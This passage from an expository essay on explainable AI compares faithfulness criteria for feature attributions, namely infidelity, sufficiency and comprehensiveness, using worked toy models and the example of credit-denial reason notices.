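Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let d be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best available simple model. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error reaches at least d.

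In the saturation example, the best linear description of the function depends on where it needs to be accurate. The gradient at x = 2 is 0, which corresponds to the constant line 1. This line is exact from x = 1 upward but wrong by 1 at x = 0. Integrated gradients corresponds to the line x/2, which is exact at 0 and 2 but wrong by 0.5 at x = 1. The line 0.25 + 0.5x keeps the largest error between 0 and 2 as small as possible, at 0.25, but it is not exact at the input, x = 2.

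The theorem is less pessimistic than its name suggests, since there is still a best explanation once a user specifies the neighbourhood and the loss. The theorem holds because a simple function cannot match a complicated one everywhere, but the neighbourhood where an explanation fails may not interest anyone.

Han and colleagues confirmed this with networks trained on tables of life-expectancy and credit data. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best when the features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. The best methods therefore depended on how the features were altered, much as they depend on the replacement value in the two-feature model.

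They also propose choosing a method whose explanation recovers the network when the network is itself linear. For continuous data, this rule favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return the weights, over integrated gradients, which returns each weight times the feature's value. But Koenen and Wright had defined weight times value as the ideal score, so the rule already assumes what the scores should show. PatternAttribution's result, (1, 0), meets neither standard.

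### Three criteria with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues turn from methods to the criteria for judging them. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicted. **Infidelity** treats the attribution scores φ as a prediction of how much s will drop when an alteration I is subtracted from the input, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

The other two criteria judge a set R of selected features, such as the two with the highest scores. **Sufficiency** is the drop when only those features remain, and **comprehensiveness** is the drop when only they are removed:

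sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(R removed)

Low values are better for infidelity and sufficiency, and high values are better for comprehensiveness.

Suppose a network can recognise a bird from either its head (x₁) or its tail (x₂) and gains some further confidence from the background (x₃):

s = 0.6 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 · x₃

All three features are 1, so s is 1. Removing a feature means setting that feature to 0. Which single feature explains the output better, the head or the background?

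| Selected feature | Score with only that feature | Sufficiency | Score without it | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | **0.4** | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.4** |

The head alone supports more of the score than the background alone, so it ranks higher on sufficiency. The background ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the score more, since the tail can replace the head but nothing can replace the background.

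Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three criteria can conflict in this way. They build a model with four on-off features whose score never falls when a feature is switched on, and compare three sets of attribution scores. They compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the top two features in each set.

| Attribution scores | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
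| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each row scores best on one criterion. A constructed example shows only that such reversals are possible, but large comparisons of real networks have found many conflicts between measures.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

Shanklin and colleagues look for the source of these conflicts by dividing each criterion into three parts: the comparisons (the altered inputs given to the model), the assessment (which model response counts in an explanation's favor) and the aggregation (how the results are combined). They rewrite eight published criteria this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. For example, comprehensiveness and the AOPC from pixel flipping both count a drop in the model's score in an explanation's favor, and both average the results. They differ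 only in their comparisons, because AOPC removes features step by step.

A change to one part can reverse a ranking. In the bird example, removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.4, while the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The table shows the infidelity of both sets of values, first for the three single removals alone and then after adding the removal of head and tail together.

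| Attribution scores | Three comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.4) | **0** | 0.09 |
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.06 | **0.045** |

Two people could both report "infidelity" and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them tested the head and tail together. The result also depends on how a measure combines its tests. Faithfulness correlation uses a correlation instead of an average error, so doubling every attribution score leaves it unchanged, but would increase infidelity if the original scores were right.

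The scheme covers only tests that alter the input and leave the model fixed, such as the pixel-flipping test in which PatternAttribution did well. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the network, and by the same rule it excludes the parameter randomization test that PatternAttribution failed.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use of an explanation can settle some of these choices, and they test the idea on credit-denial notices. A US lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored.

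Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by grouping related features into factors and comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Shapley values divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the factors with the largest shares appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks notices exactly as a version of faithfulness correlation would, so using it already commits the bank to a definition of faithfulness.

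They find two good reasons to choose a reference applicant close to the approval threshold. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and it should help people see where they fell short. One of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

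How to treat combined effects is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice listing the two largest factors would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If that figure were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

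Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also rank the notices differently here when they are applied to the log-odds. Missed payments and inquiries by themselves account for 5.5 of the 9.5 points, more than any other pair, so the bank's notice scores higher on sufficiency. A notice that names missed payments and credit use scores higher on comprehensiveness, because correcting those two would remove 7 points.

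Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always solve the problem. If a penalty applied whenever either of two factors was bad, and both were, correcting one would change nothing, and the notice might name neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open, but they ask anyone who uses the Shapley ranking to explain why shares of responsibility should decide what an applicant is told.

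### One property or an incomplete requirement

One can still hold that faithfulness is a single property that researchers have measured badly. A network does one definite thing with a given photograph, and known faults in the tests account for much of their disagreement. Rong and colleagues, for example, made the results of the two removal orders agree much more closely just by filling in removed pixels less conspicuously. Without that fix, someone might have taken the conflict for two kinds of faithfulness. This view also guards against developers looking at the results first and naming a use for the measure afterwards, which they could do if every measure had its own legitimate use.

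Shanklin and colleagues defend the other reading, that the requirement is incomplete until someone says what the explanation is for. A claim can be accurate only if it is definite, and a highlighted feature is not a definite claim. It could mean that the feature is enough to support the output, or that the output would fall without it. The bird example strongly supports this reading, because the two criteria disagree even though the whole function is known and every number is exact. The example also suggests why the two removal orders may never agree completely, since removing the most relevant pixels first resembles comprehensiveness, while removing the least relevant first resembles sufficiency.

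The bird model has only three features, so "head or tail, plus background" describes it completely and needs no choice between criteria. A defender of the single property could therefore argue that the format is at fault. But nobody can write such a sentence for VGG-16. A summary of that network has to leave something out, and what it may leave out depends on what the reader wants to do with it.

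The second reading therefore explains the conflicts that remain under exact measurement, while poor measurement is still a good explanation for many of the others. But Shanklin and colleagues overstate how much the literature agrees on. They argue that the eight criteria share one standard, the model's outputs on altered inputs, but they included only criteria that use this standard. They mention a rival view, that an explanation must match the network's internal computation. LRP distributes relevance through that computation layer by layer, so its users may well have the rival standard in mind. No choice of comparisons, assessment and aggregation would test whether an explanation meets that standard.
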